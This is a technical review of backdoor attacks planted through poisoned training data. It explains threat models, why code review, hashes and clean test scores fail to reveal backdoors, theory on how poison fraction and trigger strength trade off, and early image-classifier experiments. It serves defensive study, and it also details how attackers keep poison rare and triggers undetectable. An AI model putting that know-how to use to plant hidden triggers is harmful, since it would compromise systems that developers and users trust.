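# Backdoors planted through training data alone: why test sets and code review miss them, and which dataset monitoring can catch them

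## How a backdoor enters through training data

A machine-learning model gets most of its behaviour from examples. During training, it learns patterns in the data that developers have collected, including any that an outsider planted there. Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with those examples. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generates signatures for computer worms, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

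A backdoor is a form of poisoning designed to go unnoticed. In ordinary software, a backdoor is malicious code that lets an attacker in, for instance with a secret password, while the program works normally for everybody else. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) drew the parallel with learning systems. For example, a company might replace its badge readers with a face recognition system that works for all the staff but also takes anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses for an employee with access to most rooms. Experiments in that paper and in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that such attacks work on neural networks.

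A backdoor in a model is harder for defenders to find than a software backdoor, which is code that a reviewer can read. The model's backdoor starts as some odd examples in a very large dataset, and by the time anyone deploys the model, it is spread across millions of learned numbers that are close to unreadable.

### The parts of a pipeline, and who can reach them

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, such as ships, trucks and dogs. She obtains a training set of 50,000 labelled photographs, 5,000 per class. She also keeps a separate test set of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 per class, whose labels she has checked herself. (CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has the same two sizes.) She chooses the neural network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Her training code then repeatedly runs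 the training photographs through the network and adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, to reduce its errors. Finally, she evaluates the finished model on the test set, which played no part in training.

Different people have access to these parts. The developer's engineers control the architecture and the training code, though the code usually relies on libraries that outsiders maintain. Whoever runs the training or stores the resulting weights can alter them. This may be a cloud provider or the host of a public repository from which the developer downloads a ready-made model. The test set is normally small, and few people have access to it.

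Most computer security tries to keep outsiders away from a system, but people who build datasets let outsiders contribute, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). An outsider can put altered material on the web and wait for a collection program to pick it up, or send samples straight to a service that learns from its users, such as a spam filter. The attacker may also be a data supplier, an intruder or an insider, according to *PiDAn* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors. Chen and colleagues thought one compromised member of an in-house data team would be enough to plant a backdoor.

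### The poisoned training set as a formula

An attacker now wants the developer's model to answer "ship" whenever a certain small mark appears in a photograph, whatever else the photograph shows. The mark is the trigger, and the *backdoor pattern* entry in NIST's online glossary gives a square of white pixels as an example. The backdoor is the behaviour the attacker chose, which appears only when the trigger is present. NIST's *backdoor poisoning attack* entry is worded broadly enough to cover any behaviour. It has to be, because an image classifier would only give a wrong label, while a language model can respond to a trigger phrase with text such as an insult or insecure code.

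Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, write the poisoned training set like this:

D′ = (D ∖ {(xⱼ, yⱼ) : j ∈ S}) ∪ {(τ(xⱼ), yₜ) : j ∈ S}

Here D is the clean training set, a list of N pairs, each an image x and its label y. S is the set of positions of the samples the attacker selects, all from classes other than the target. The operation τ puts the trigger on an image, and yₜ is the target label, "ship". The attacker replaces each selected sample with the same image, now with the trigger on it and labeled "ship".

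The poison fraction is the number of poisoned samples divided by the total number of training samples. In the example, the attacker selects 500 of the 50,000 photographs, or 1%. That is high by the standards of current research. Yang and colleagues used 0.04%, or 20 images, on CIFAR-10. Some attacks, such as Chen and colleagues', add poisoned samples and leave the originals in place. The developer would then have 50,500 photographs and a poison fraction of 0.99%, a difference too small to matter here.

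The model learns the trigger because doing so reduces its training error. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025), a paper on backdoors in tabular data, writes the quantity that training minimises as the sum of the errors on the clean samples plus the sum of the errors on the poisoned ones. In the example, the first sum has 49,500 terms and the second has 500. The training code adds up all 50,000 in the same way, and nothing in it distinguishes the clean terms from the poisoned ones. To reduce the second sum, the network has to connect 500 pictures of dogs, trucks and frogs with the label "ship", and as Goldblum and colleagues explain, only the trigger provides that connection. The trigger is also easy to learn. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), large networks have enough spare capacity to memorise a few unusual samples without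 getting noticeably worse at the ordinary ones.

A backdoor's effect is measured by clean accuracy, which is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. In an invented example, a model trained on D labels 9,400 of 10,000 test photographs correctly and a model trained on D′ labels 9,390 correctly, so clean accuracy drops from 94.0% to 93.9%. To measure the attack success rate, somebody who knows the trigger has to add it to the 9,000 test photographs that do not show ships and count how many the second model labels as ships. If it labels 8,730 of them as ships, the rate is 97%. Photographs of real ships are left out because a working model would label them as ships anyway. Chen and colleagues gave a rate above 90% as an example of an attacker's goal.

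### What the attacker may touch and need not know

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change and what they know. In training-only poisoning, the attacker changes training samples but does not touch the test data, architecture, training code or finished weights. The poisoned samples alter the weights only through the developer's own training run.

The attacker needs little information. In Yang and colleagues' threat model, he has a copy of the clean training set but does not know the victim's architecture, weights, optimiser, starting values or training procedure. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only the samples he contributes. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) describes a supply chain in which each supplier delivers one class of images, and the one malicious supplier sees only his own class. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) describes the standard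 threat model for backdoor attacks as control of a fraction of the data, with no knowledge of the model and no control over its training. It studies an attacker who can poison the data only once, either before the first training run or before a later update.

*BadNets* is often cited as the founding demonstration, but its attacker could do far more than alter data. He trained the network from a design the user sent and returned the weights, so he could change the learning rate or even write the weights by hand. The results of Gu and colleagues therefore do not by themselves show that altered data is enough. Showing that requires work in which the attacker never touches the training run.

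Attackers face limits on how much data they can poison. *Mithridates* (2023), which aims to help engineers measure how exposed their own pipelines are, argues that the resources an attacker needs grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data compromised. Platforms moderate what users upload, and data collectors may set quotas so that no single source supplies too much. Slipping in one account's worth of images may be easy, but supplying a large part of a dataset means creating and maintaining many accounts without attracting notice. Attackers, and the researchers who imitate them, are therefore interested in very small poison fractions.

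The attacker also has to get the trigger into an input to the deployed model, or the backdoor has no effect. NIST therefore classes backdoor poisoning with attacks that require control of both training data and "testing data". Here "testing data" means the inputs the model receives in use, not the developer's held-out test set, which the attacker never has to touch. Because backdoors need a trigger after training, Goldblum and colleagues reserve "training-only attacks" for poisoning that works without one. Their term would therefore exclude the backdoors covered in this report.

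### Which checks could notice which attack

Tajalli and colleagues list three ways to plant a backdoor: altering the data, the training code, or the weights. An attacker could also tamper with the training set and the held-out test set together. The table compares these four attacks against checks that a careful developer might run. A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. "Yes" means that the check covers the place where the tampering is, so it could detect the tampering but might not.

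| Attack | Code review | File hash of the test set | Clean test score | Inspection of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-only poisoning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Altered training code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Altered weights | No | No | No | No |
| Altered training and test data | No | Yes, if the hash predates the tampering | No | Yes |

Altering the training code is nearly the opposite of poisoning only the training data. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attack on the code that computes the network's error. The attacker cannot modify the training data, but the altered code creates poisoned inputs during training, so inspecting every image in the stored dataset would reveal nothing wrong. Code review could catch this attack, although the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that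 auditing this kind of code is hard in practice. Backdoors in the architecture belong in the same category when the architecture is written as code.

The row for altered weights has no "yes" because all four checks cover either stages before the model is finished or its ordinary behaviour. A hash of the weights file, recorded when training ended, would expose a later swap. If the trainer is dishonest, the hash fails too, and the remedy is to retrain the model somewhere else.

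In the last row, the test set's hash becomes useful because it can reveal that someone altered the stored test set. An attacker gains little from altering it, since a clean test set would not expose his backdoor anyway, and he risks being caught. But both sets can also end up poisoned by accident. If a developer receives one large collection that is already poisoned and cuts her test set from it at random, about one test photograph in a hundred will carry the trigger and the false label. A model with the backdoor will label those photographs "ship", match the false labels, and score slightly better than a model without the backdoor. The hash can't detect this, because she recorded it when the test set was already poisoned.

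### The 50,000 photographs, check by check

The developer who kept her test set separate recorded hashes of the training code, the file that describes the architecture, and the 10,000 test photographs on the day she approved her pipeline. The attacker later replaced 500 training photographs. Before release, she compared all three with the approved versions.

The training code matches the approved version byte for byte, because nobody edited it. A reviewer who read every line would find a correct program, and it did minimise the error over the 50,000 samples it received. The architecture file also matches, as does the test set of 10,000 photographs, so she can be confident that nobody has tampered with the test. The weights have no approved version to match, because each training run produces new ones, and the usual randomness in training would make even two untampered runs differ.

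She still has the test score, which is 93.9% where she might have expected 94.0%. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily produce a gap of ten photographs in 10,000. The score is the share of 10,000 test photographs that the model labels correctly, and none of them carries the trigger, so it doesn't measure what the model does with a triggered photograph. A test set ten times as large from the same source would measure the same quantity more precisely. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) notes that natural data hardly ever contain the trigger, so the attack leaves a model's general performance unaltered.

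She could in theory measure the attack success rate instead. For that she would need to know the trigger, and only the attacker does.

Watching the training run would probably not help either. *MetaPoison* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 training runs at several levels of poisoning, with 72 curves for each level, and found that accuracy on held-out images settled at about 80% and looked the same with or without poisoning. The attack changed the model's answer on a chosen image and used no trigger, so this is evidence by analogy. In both kinds of attack, though, the harm falls on inputs outside the held-out set.

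The attacker also needs the model to score well on the test set. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the user accepts a model only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a target. *Mithridates* makes the same assumption, because otherwise nobody would deploy the model and the backdoor would be worthless. A skilled attacker's model will reach the target, so a good score is very little evidence that a model has no backdoor.

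Only the training set differs from its clean version. A hash would reveal the change if somebody had recorded one while the set was still clean, but often nobody could have. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* notes that cryptographic methods can protect a dataset on its way from supplier to developer but cannot show that the content was sound when it left. If the attacker altered the data before the supplier packaged it, every hash would match, including the training set's.

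### Poisoning that lowers quality

Much of the older work on poisoning concerns attackers who want the model to perform badly. NIST calls these availability attacks, since a model that nobody can rely on is effectively out of service. They are easier to detect than backdoors because, according to NIST, they cause a large drop in performance that standard metrics usually reveal. The simplest kind, in which the attacker only mislabels samples, may also require mislabeling a large share of the training set.

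Poisoning aimed at a single class falls in between. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack that altered 10% of the training data and caused the model to misclassify one class 99% of the time. In the ten-class example, the model would classify only about 10 of that class's 1,000 test photographs correctly, and its overall score would fall by about nine percentage points, which the developer would notice. She might not notice an attack on a small subgroup within a class, which *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* flags as harder to detect. An attack on only a few chosen inputs is targeted poisoning of the *MetaPoison* kind. It is as hard to notice as a backdoor but much narrower, because the attacker has to choose his inputs in advance, whereas a backdoor trigger works on any picture he can put it on.

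The attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) says that poisoning that lowers a model's quality often assumes the attacker knows the target model and its training method, while a backdoor attack typically needs only access to the training data. It also says that authors sometimes use "data poisoning" for both. A defence described as stopping data poisoning may therefore have been tested only against the kind that lowers quality.

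### Wrong labels and right ones

The formula above describes dirty-label poisoning. Each of the 500 poisoned photographs shows something other than a ship but is labelled "ship", so a person who looks at one can see that the label is wrong. However, a reviewer who draws 100 of the 50,000 photographs at random will find one poisoned photograph on average, and about 37 times in 100 will find none. If she does find a dog labelled "ship", she could take it for an ordinary mistake, since unpoisoned datasets also contain wrong labels, in some cases as many as 30% according to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*. She might learn more from the class totals, because the dataset should have 5,000 ships and now has 5,500 photographs labelled "ship". But this check works only because the dataset is supposed to be balanced, and data collected in the wild rarely have a known correct total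 for each class.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes images but leaves every label as it was. To target the ship class, he adds the trigger only to photographs that show ships. The formula is the same, except that S now contains only samples from the target class, so yⱼ equals yₜ. With 500 poisoned samples, a tenth of the ship photographs would carry the trigger, but the class total would stay at 5,000 and a person checking the labels would approve every one.

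Correct labels make the attack harder. A network can recognise these photographs as ships from the ships in them, so it is less likely to rely on the trigger, and NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples to work. NIST also considers them the more realistic threat, because in many settings the attacker doesn't control the labels. Its example, from its discussion of poisoning in general, is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service but antivirus software or another outside process labels it. The malicious supplier in *Wicked Oddities* is in a similar position, since he supplies only one class and has no other labels to use.

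"Clean" describes only the label. Goldblum and colleagues complained that many supposedly clean-label, trigger-free attacks altered the pictures so heavily that the damage was visible. A checker who only asks whether the label fits the picture would still pass them.

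## What theory says about clean test scores

The developer's model scored 93.9% on clean photographs, where she might have expected 94.0%. The drop a backdoor should cause depends on how often the trigger appears in the test set and how much the poisoned samples affect the model's answers on inputs without the trigger. Simple mathematical models estimate both.

### How often a test set contains the trigger

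Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in a share q of inputs, and the test inputs are independent draws from the same source. The probability that none of n test inputs contains the trigger is (1 − q)ⁿ. If the trigger appears in one photograph in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 photographs has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. If it appears in one in 10,000, the chance is still 37%.

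The few triggered photographs that do get in can't change the score much. Suppose a backdoored model and a clean model give the same answer on every input without the trigger. They can disagree only on triggered inputs, so their accuracies differ by at most q. In the ship example the difference would be nearer 0.8q, because the backdoored model still labels real ships correctly and the clean model makes some errors.

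That difference is detectable only if it is large compared with sampling error. Another sample of 10,000 photographs would contain a few more or a few fewer hard ones, which would change the score. For a model with true accuracy A, the standard error of the score on n photographs is √(A(1 − A)/n). At 95% accuracy and n = 10,000, this is 0.22 percentage points, or about 22 photographs. The drop in accuracy from the backdoor therefore stays below one standard error unless the trigger occurs naturally in more than 0.22% of inputs, and an attacker has good reason to choose a rarer trigger.

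Larger test sets help slowly, since the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n. If a trigger appears in one photograph in 100,000, the backdoor can lower the test score by at most 0.001 percentage points. The developer would need about 1.9 billion test photographs to bring two standard errors down to that size. She would also need to know, just as precisely, what the model would have scored without the backdoor.

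She would do better to look at the errors one by one. If the trigger occurs in 0.1% of photographs, about ten of her test photographs carry it. Of the model's roughly 500 errors, eight or nine would be pictures of other things with the same mark, all of which the model labelled "ship". A person might notice that. If the trigger were much rarer, the test set would contain too few marked photographs to show a pattern.

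All of this assumes that the backdoor doesn't affect inputs without the trigger. But poisoned samples change the weights, which the model uses for every input.

### Why clean loss barely moves near an optimum

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on average. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that under certain conditions the loss on clean data rises only with the square of the poison fraction. The full argument is short for a model with a single weight θ.

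Let ε be the poison fraction, C(θ) the average loss on clean samples and B(θ) the average loss on poisoned ones. Training on the mixture minimises

L(θ) = (1 − ε)·C(θ) + ε·B(θ).

Let θ₀ be the weight that minimises the clean loss C. The slope of C is zero there, and close by it grows in proportion to the distance from θ₀, so it is roughly H·(θ − θ₀), where H is the curvature of C. The slope of B near θ₀ is roughly a constant, g. Training on the mixture ends where the combined slope is zero:

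(1 − ε)·H·(θ − θ₀) + ε·g ≈ 0, which for small ε gives θ − θ₀ ≈ −ε·g/H.

The weight has moved by a distance proportional to ε. Near its minimum, however, the clean loss is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, and a small step sideways costs half the curvature times the square of the step:

C(θ) − C(θ₀) ≈ ½·H·(θ − θ₀)² ≈ ε²·g²/(2H).

With many weights, H becomes a matrix of curvatures and the result is the same. If 10% poison raised the clean loss by 0.05, then 1% would raise it by 0.0005 and 0.1% by 0.000005.

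The proof assumes that the loss functions are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near θ₀, and that training reaches the optimum of the mixed loss. It also assumes that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction from θ₀ and that the test loss has its minimum there too. It uses averages over unlimited data, so it does not cover chance differences between finite training sets. Under these conditions, only whole-number powers of ε can appear in the test loss, and the zero slope at θ₀ removes the first power.

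### Training runs that break the quadratic law

Halder and colleagues also trained language models, and the models did not follow the quadratic law. They pretrained models patterned on OLMo, an open family of language models, with random poisoning at several poison fractions. Each poisoned model had a clean twin with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. On held-out clean text they compared the two models' perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, which is the exponential of its average loss per token. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

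Δ ≈ K·εᵃ,

in which the exponent a was not a whole number. Both a and K drifted as training went on, and at a comparable stage of training both were higher for larger models.

The exponent a makes a large difference at small poison fractions. Cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the extra perplexity 10,000-fold if a is 2, 1,000-fold if a is 1.5, and 100-fold if a is 1. If a is below 2, small amounts of poison reduce clean performance more than the bowl argument implies.

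If a is fractional, at least one condition of the proof must fail. Early stopping is an obvious candidate, but it doesn't explain the measurements on its own. Developers stop pretraining before the model reaches an optimum, so the clean loss still has a nonzero gradient at the final weights. Halder and colleagues show that this adds a term proportional to ε, which is still a whole-number power.

They emphasize flat directions more. The bowl argument divides by the curvature H, so where H is close to zero, even a little poison can move the weights a long way. In a model with 168 million parameters, trained on up to 3 billion tokens, they found signs of many nearly flat directions. Training makes progress in steep directions first and in flat ones later. A longer run therefore lets the model learn more from the clean data, but it also spreads the poison's influence into more flat directions.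 Suppose the amount left to learn from clean data shrinks with training time T as T^−β, and the poison's effect grows as T^γ. The two balance at a training time that depends on ε, where the exponent on ε is 2β/(β + γ). With β = 2 and γ = 1, for instance, it would be 4/3.

This explanation is plausible, but Halder and colleagues call its link to language models a modelling hypothesis. It also holds only if the training runs lasted about as long as the balance time, which they assume without measuring it.

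They do prove a fractional exponent for a much simpler learner, a form of linear regression where each training sample affects exactly one parameter. The data contain occasional extreme values, which the learner clips. If each parameter has thousands of samples, a share ε of them is poisoned, so the parameter shifts in proportion to ε and its squared error grows with ε². If each parameter has only a handful of samples, most parameters have no poisoned samples, but a single one can shift a parameter a long way because there is little clean data to outweigh it. The total damage then grows with the number of parameters affected, which is proportional to ε.

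Clipping lowers both exponents further, because the best clipping level rises as poison gets rarer, which lets each poisoned sample do more harm. For one typical distribution of extreme values, the final exponents are 1 with ample data and 0.5 with scarce data, and simulations agreed with both. At 0.5, a hundredfold cut in poison reduces the damage only tenfold. So the ratio of data to parameters matters too, and it can be low for large networks because they have so many parameters.

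None of these runs involved a backdoor. Halder and colleagues studied general degradation, measured no attack success rate, and used larger poison fractions than attack research does. Random corruption also contradicts the clean data throughout, whereas a backdoor's samples contradict them only when the trigger is present, and this difference probably matters here. The fractional exponent is therefore a good reason to distrust the quadratic law for large language models, but much weaker evidence that a backdoor would show up in their clean loss.

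### Trading poisoned samples for a stronger trigger

The bowl argument doesn't show that the backdoor would work. If the weights move only by a distance proportional to ε, the model's answers on triggered inputs might hardly change either. A stronger trigger can make up for the small change in the weights, and *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how strong it has to be in an exactly solvable model.

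The inputs fall into two classes of equal size. Each class is a Gaussian (bell-curve) cloud of points around its own centre, and both clouds have the same shape. The attacker takes a share p of one class, moves each selected point a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives it the other class's label. The shift is the trigger, and its strength α stands for how visible it is. The poison fraction over the whole training set is p/2. In the main results, the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, so a model trained on clean data would ignore it.

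The classifier is a single artificial neuron with the output

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)·(u·x)² + c,

and the sign of f decides the class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term responds to how far the input lies along a direction u. Seddik and Seddik compare two versions. One keeps β at zero, which leaves only the linear classifier. It represents networks whose internal features hardly change during training. The other points u at the trigger, after a correction for the shape of the clouds, and lets training set β. It represents feature learning, in which a network builds its internal features from the data, as modern networks do.

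In both versions, clean accuracy differs from the unpoisoned value only by a term in p². The extra samples with the target label push the decision boundary towards the source class, from which the attacker took the samples. This lowers accuracy on clean inputs from the source class and raises it on clean inputs from the target class, and to first order the two changes cancel in the average.

That suggests looking at each class separately. If the clouds are far enough apart to give 93.3% clean accuracy, then by the formulas in the proof, p = 1% lowers accuracy on the source class by about 0.28 percentage points and raises it on the target class by the same amount. With 5,000 test inputs per class, the standard error for one class is 0.35 points, so the developer could not tell this shift from noise. At p = 10%, the shift would be ten times as large, and she probably could detect it.

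Seddik and Seddik define the budget curve as the smallest trigger strength α, for each value of p, that reaches a given attack success rate. For the linear classifier, poisoning tilts the weights against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to pα. The trigger shifts a test input by α along that direction, so the tilt changes the input's score by an amount proportional to pα². To keep the same success rate with less poison, the attacker must keep pα² constant, so α must grow as p^(−1/2).

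With feature learning, the poisoned samples give the squared term a curvature β proportional to p·α². The term multiplies β by the square of the input's position along u, which contributes another factor of α². The change in score is therefore proportional to p·α⁴, so α needs to grow only as p^(−1/4) as p shrinks.

If the attacker cuts the amount of poison a hundredfold, the trigger must become 10 times stronger without feature learning and about 3.2 times stronger with it. In the example with 93.3% clean accuracy and a target attack success rate of 90%, the linear classifier requires a trigger about 4 times as strong as the feature learner does at p = 1%, and about 13 times as strong at p = 0.01%. An auditor who relied on the linear estimate would overestimate by that factor how strong, and therefore how conspicuous, a trigger must be when poison is rare. Feature learning doesn't raise the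 highest attack success rate that a very strong trigger can reach. For small p, that limit is about 98.5% in this example with or without feature learning.

Pointing u at the trigger in advance might give the attack an unfair advantage, so Seddik and Seddik also ran a version in which training chose u by itself, with p = 10%. The direction it found had between 64% and 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger, and the attack success rate came within 0.03 of the best that any direction could give. Partial overlap is generally enough, because the law more favorable to the attacker applies once the overlap exceeds roughly p^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 32% at p = 1% and 10% at p = 0.01%.

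The checks on image data used pairs of classes from three standard datasets: the handwritten digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. As p varied from 1% to 36%, the fitted exponents were close to −1/4 with feature learning and −1/2 without it. The table gives attack success rates at p = 1%.

| Dataset | Strength 1, linear | Strength 1, feature learning | Strength 3, linear | Strength 3, feature learning |
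|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15% | 97% | 28% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7% | 95% | 10% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 53% | 28% | 97% |

The weaker trigger had essentially no effect on the linear classifiers. Their clean accuracies were 85%, 94% and 66%, so they misclassified about 15%, 6% and 34% of inputs without any trigger. For both kinds of classifier, clean accuracy varied by at most one percentage point as p rose from 1% to 5%.

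For these checks, Seddik and Seddik measured the average and spread of each class of images, then drew 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian clouds with those values. The fitted exponents therefore confirm the calculation for realistic parameters, but they don't test whether real images behave like Gaussian clouds. In the theory, both versions have nearly the same clean accuracy, yet on MNIST the feature learner scored 97% and the linear classifier 85%, so their attack success rates are not quite comparable. In a separate experiment with a neural network, training with feature learning required a weaker trigger at every poison fraction tested, on all three image datasets and on synthetic data. This supports the idea that the effect has the same direction in models larger than a single neuron.

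Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes, but it matches that finding only partly. If the attacker keeps the number of poisoned samples fixed while the clean dataset grows tenfold, the poisoned fraction p falls about tenfold and the trigger has to become about 1.8 times stronger. The same number of samples would work without a stronger trigger only if the exponent on p were zero.

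### Spare capacity for a backdoor

The framework in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) does yield a constant number. Manoj and Blum address the more basic question of which learning problems allow a backdoor at all, and they answer it with a quantity called memorization capacity.

Let H be the set of all classifiers that training could return, and let h\* be the one that labels every input correctly. Some groups of inputs practically never occur, such as photographs with the attacker's mark. H can memorize k such groups on top of h\* if the groups don't overlap and, for every way of giving each group one of the two labels, H contains a classifier that assigns those labels and still agrees with h\* on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The memorization capacity is the largest k that H can memorize in this way. For a backdoor, the relevant groups are those that the attacker can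 produce by adding an allowed trigger to all inputs outside the target class.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible in their setting exactly when this capacity is at least one. The setting has two reasonably balanced classes, clean data with no label errors, and triggers that never change an input's true class. The attacker uses dirty-label poisoning, and the learner picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the training set (empirical risk minimisation). The attack must work however many clean samples the developer collects.

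A capacity of one is sufficient because H then contains a classifier that is right on ordinary inputs and gives the attacker's label to triggered ones. This classifier makes no errors on the poisoned training set, so the learner will return it or another classifier with no errors. A classifier that fits enough random examples of a pattern will usually get new examples right too. This applies to both the clean samples and the attacker's, so the returned classifier will usually label new ordinary inputs correctly and give new triggered inputs the attacker's label.

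A nonzero capacity is also necessary. If the capacity is zero, every classifier in H that gives the attacker's label to all triggered inputs must also misclassify some share of ordinary ones. Once the developer has enough clean data, her training set will include some of those ordinary inputs, and fitting the attacker's pattern will cause training errors. The attack then doesn't meet the requirement that it work with any amount of clean data.

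Spare capacity can come from parts of the input that never vary in ordinary data. If one corner pixel is black in every ordinary photograph, a linear classifier's weight on that pixel has no effect on ordinary inputs, so training can set it to anything, including a value that makes a bright corner decide the answer. More generally, if inputs have d numbers but ordinary data vary in only s independent directions, a linear classifier has a memorization capacity of at least d − s. When ordinary data fill a solid convex region and the classifier's boundary must pass through the origin, the capacity is zero and no backdoor is possible.

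A classifier can have this capacity even without unused directions. Manoj and Blum also consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with classifiers that can switch between the two labels up to d times. If the correct labelling needs only s switches, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. Ordinary data cover the whole range, but the spare switches can change the label at single points that ordinary inputs never land on.

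When the capacity is at least one, the classifier with the backdoor agrees with the correct one on ordinary inputs with probability 1. This is the extreme case of the sampling argument, where q is zero and a test set of any size from the same source would give both classifiers the same score.

The theorem also gives a sufficient number of poisoned samples, which grows in proportion to (V + log(1/δ))/e. Here e is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. This number does not depend on the size of the clean dataset, so the poison fraction can shrink towards zero as the developer collects more clean data, and the attack will still work. Guarantees of this form belong to PAC learning, the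 standard theory of how many samples a learner needs, and *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) presents the framework under that heading.

### Filtering poison and learning a robust classifier

A learner with some idea of the possible triggers can do more than one that only minimises training errors. Manoj and Blum's learner takes a list of possible triggers and minimises the robust loss, which counts a sample as an error if any trigger on the list would make the classifier mislabel it. With enough clean data, the learner either finds a classifier that resists all of those triggers or has a high robust loss on the training set, which is a sign of tampering. In a small trial on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the poison fraction, and classifiers with a low robust loss in training also had a low one in testing.

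This check raises the question of whether a developer could skip the search for poisoned samples and just train a classifier that no trigger can fool. Manoj and Blum show that, under their assumptions, the two tasks are nearly equivalent:

- If an algorithm can remove enough poison while keeping almost all the clean samples, then minimising the robust loss on what remains gives a robust classifier. The proof covers poison fractions up to one third.
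- If an algorithm can learn a robust classifier from a poisoned training set, then another algorithm can use it to filter the set. Here the proof covers filtering at poison fractions up to one sixth, and requires the robust learner to tolerate twice the fraction present.

The second direction is more surprising because a defence that isn't designed to find poisoned samples still provides the information needed to find them. A robust classifier labels an image of a dog "dog" even when the image contains the trigger. The poisoned sample is labelled "ship", so the disagreement marks it as suspicious.

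The equivalence concerns how much data an algorithm needs, so it does not show that either task is easy. Minimising the robust loss may still take an impractical amount of computation. The equivalence also depends on the list of allowed triggers. Without assumptions of that kind, a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

### From solvable models to large networks

The formula for the number of poisoned samples shows how far these theories are from practice. The VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least comparable to its number of weights, so for a network with ten million weights the formula gives tens of millions of poisoned samples or more. Yang and colleagues used 20 on CIFAR-10. The theorem guarantees success against every classifier that fits the training data, but real training favours some of these classifiers over others, probably including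 those that pick up a simple trigger quickly. The theorem does not account for this. It gives a reason why the number of poisoned samples could matter more than the fraction, but no usable estimate of the number.

The theory's assumptions also fit language models poorly. Manoj and Blum's result requires a classifier with zero error on the training set. In ordinary text, many different words can follow the same passage, so no model of realistic size predicts all of its pretraining data perfectly. The Gaussian model measures a trigger's strength by how far it shifts an input. A phrase has no obvious equivalent, so it's unclear what a phrase 3.2 times stronger would be.

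Seddik and Seddik leave finite training sets, networks with a general hidden layer, and a full theory of learned feature directions to future work. Their analysis and Manoj and Blum's both rely on wrong labels, so neither gives the number of samples that clean-label poisoning would need.

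## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

To find out how many poisoned samples it takes to backdoor a real network, researchers poison a public image dataset, train a network on it, and count how often the trigger works. In the earliest experiments the attacker also ran the training, but in later ones the attacker could only contribute a few images.

### A dishonest trainer

Gu and colleagues studied an attacker who also runs the training. They started with MNIST, where their network scored 99.5% after clean training. To plant a backdoor, they added copies of training images, each with one bright pixel in a corner and a false label, and trained the network again. They did this for all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell, while the attack success rate never dropped below 99.9%. In a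 more demanding version, the trigger made the network classify every digit as the next one up. This worked on 99.4% of triggered digits, and clean accuracy stayed at 99.5%. A poison fraction of 10% was enough, and higher fractions made the trigger more reliable but increased the errors on clean digits.

MNIST is an easy target, though, because the corner they chose is dark in every clean image, like the unused pixel in Manoj and Blum's argument.

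Their second dataset was harder. It contained 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning). The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the network to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The network trained on clean data had an average accuracy of 90.0%. When the sticker was a yellow square, the backdoored network's average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, and the attack succeeded on 90.3% of stop signs. The corresponding figures were 87.1% and 94.2% for a picture of a bomb, and 90.2% and 93.7% for a picture of a flower.

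Accuracy changed more in one class than the averages show. With the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a developer who knew what to expect for each class might well have noticed. Speed-limit signs were the target class. In Seddik and Seddik's Gaussian model, the target class should gain accuracy and the source class should lose it. The theory is right that accuracy is worth checking for each class, but it may be wrong about which class loses accuracy.

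Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it shows that a trigger added digitally to the training images can work as a physical object.

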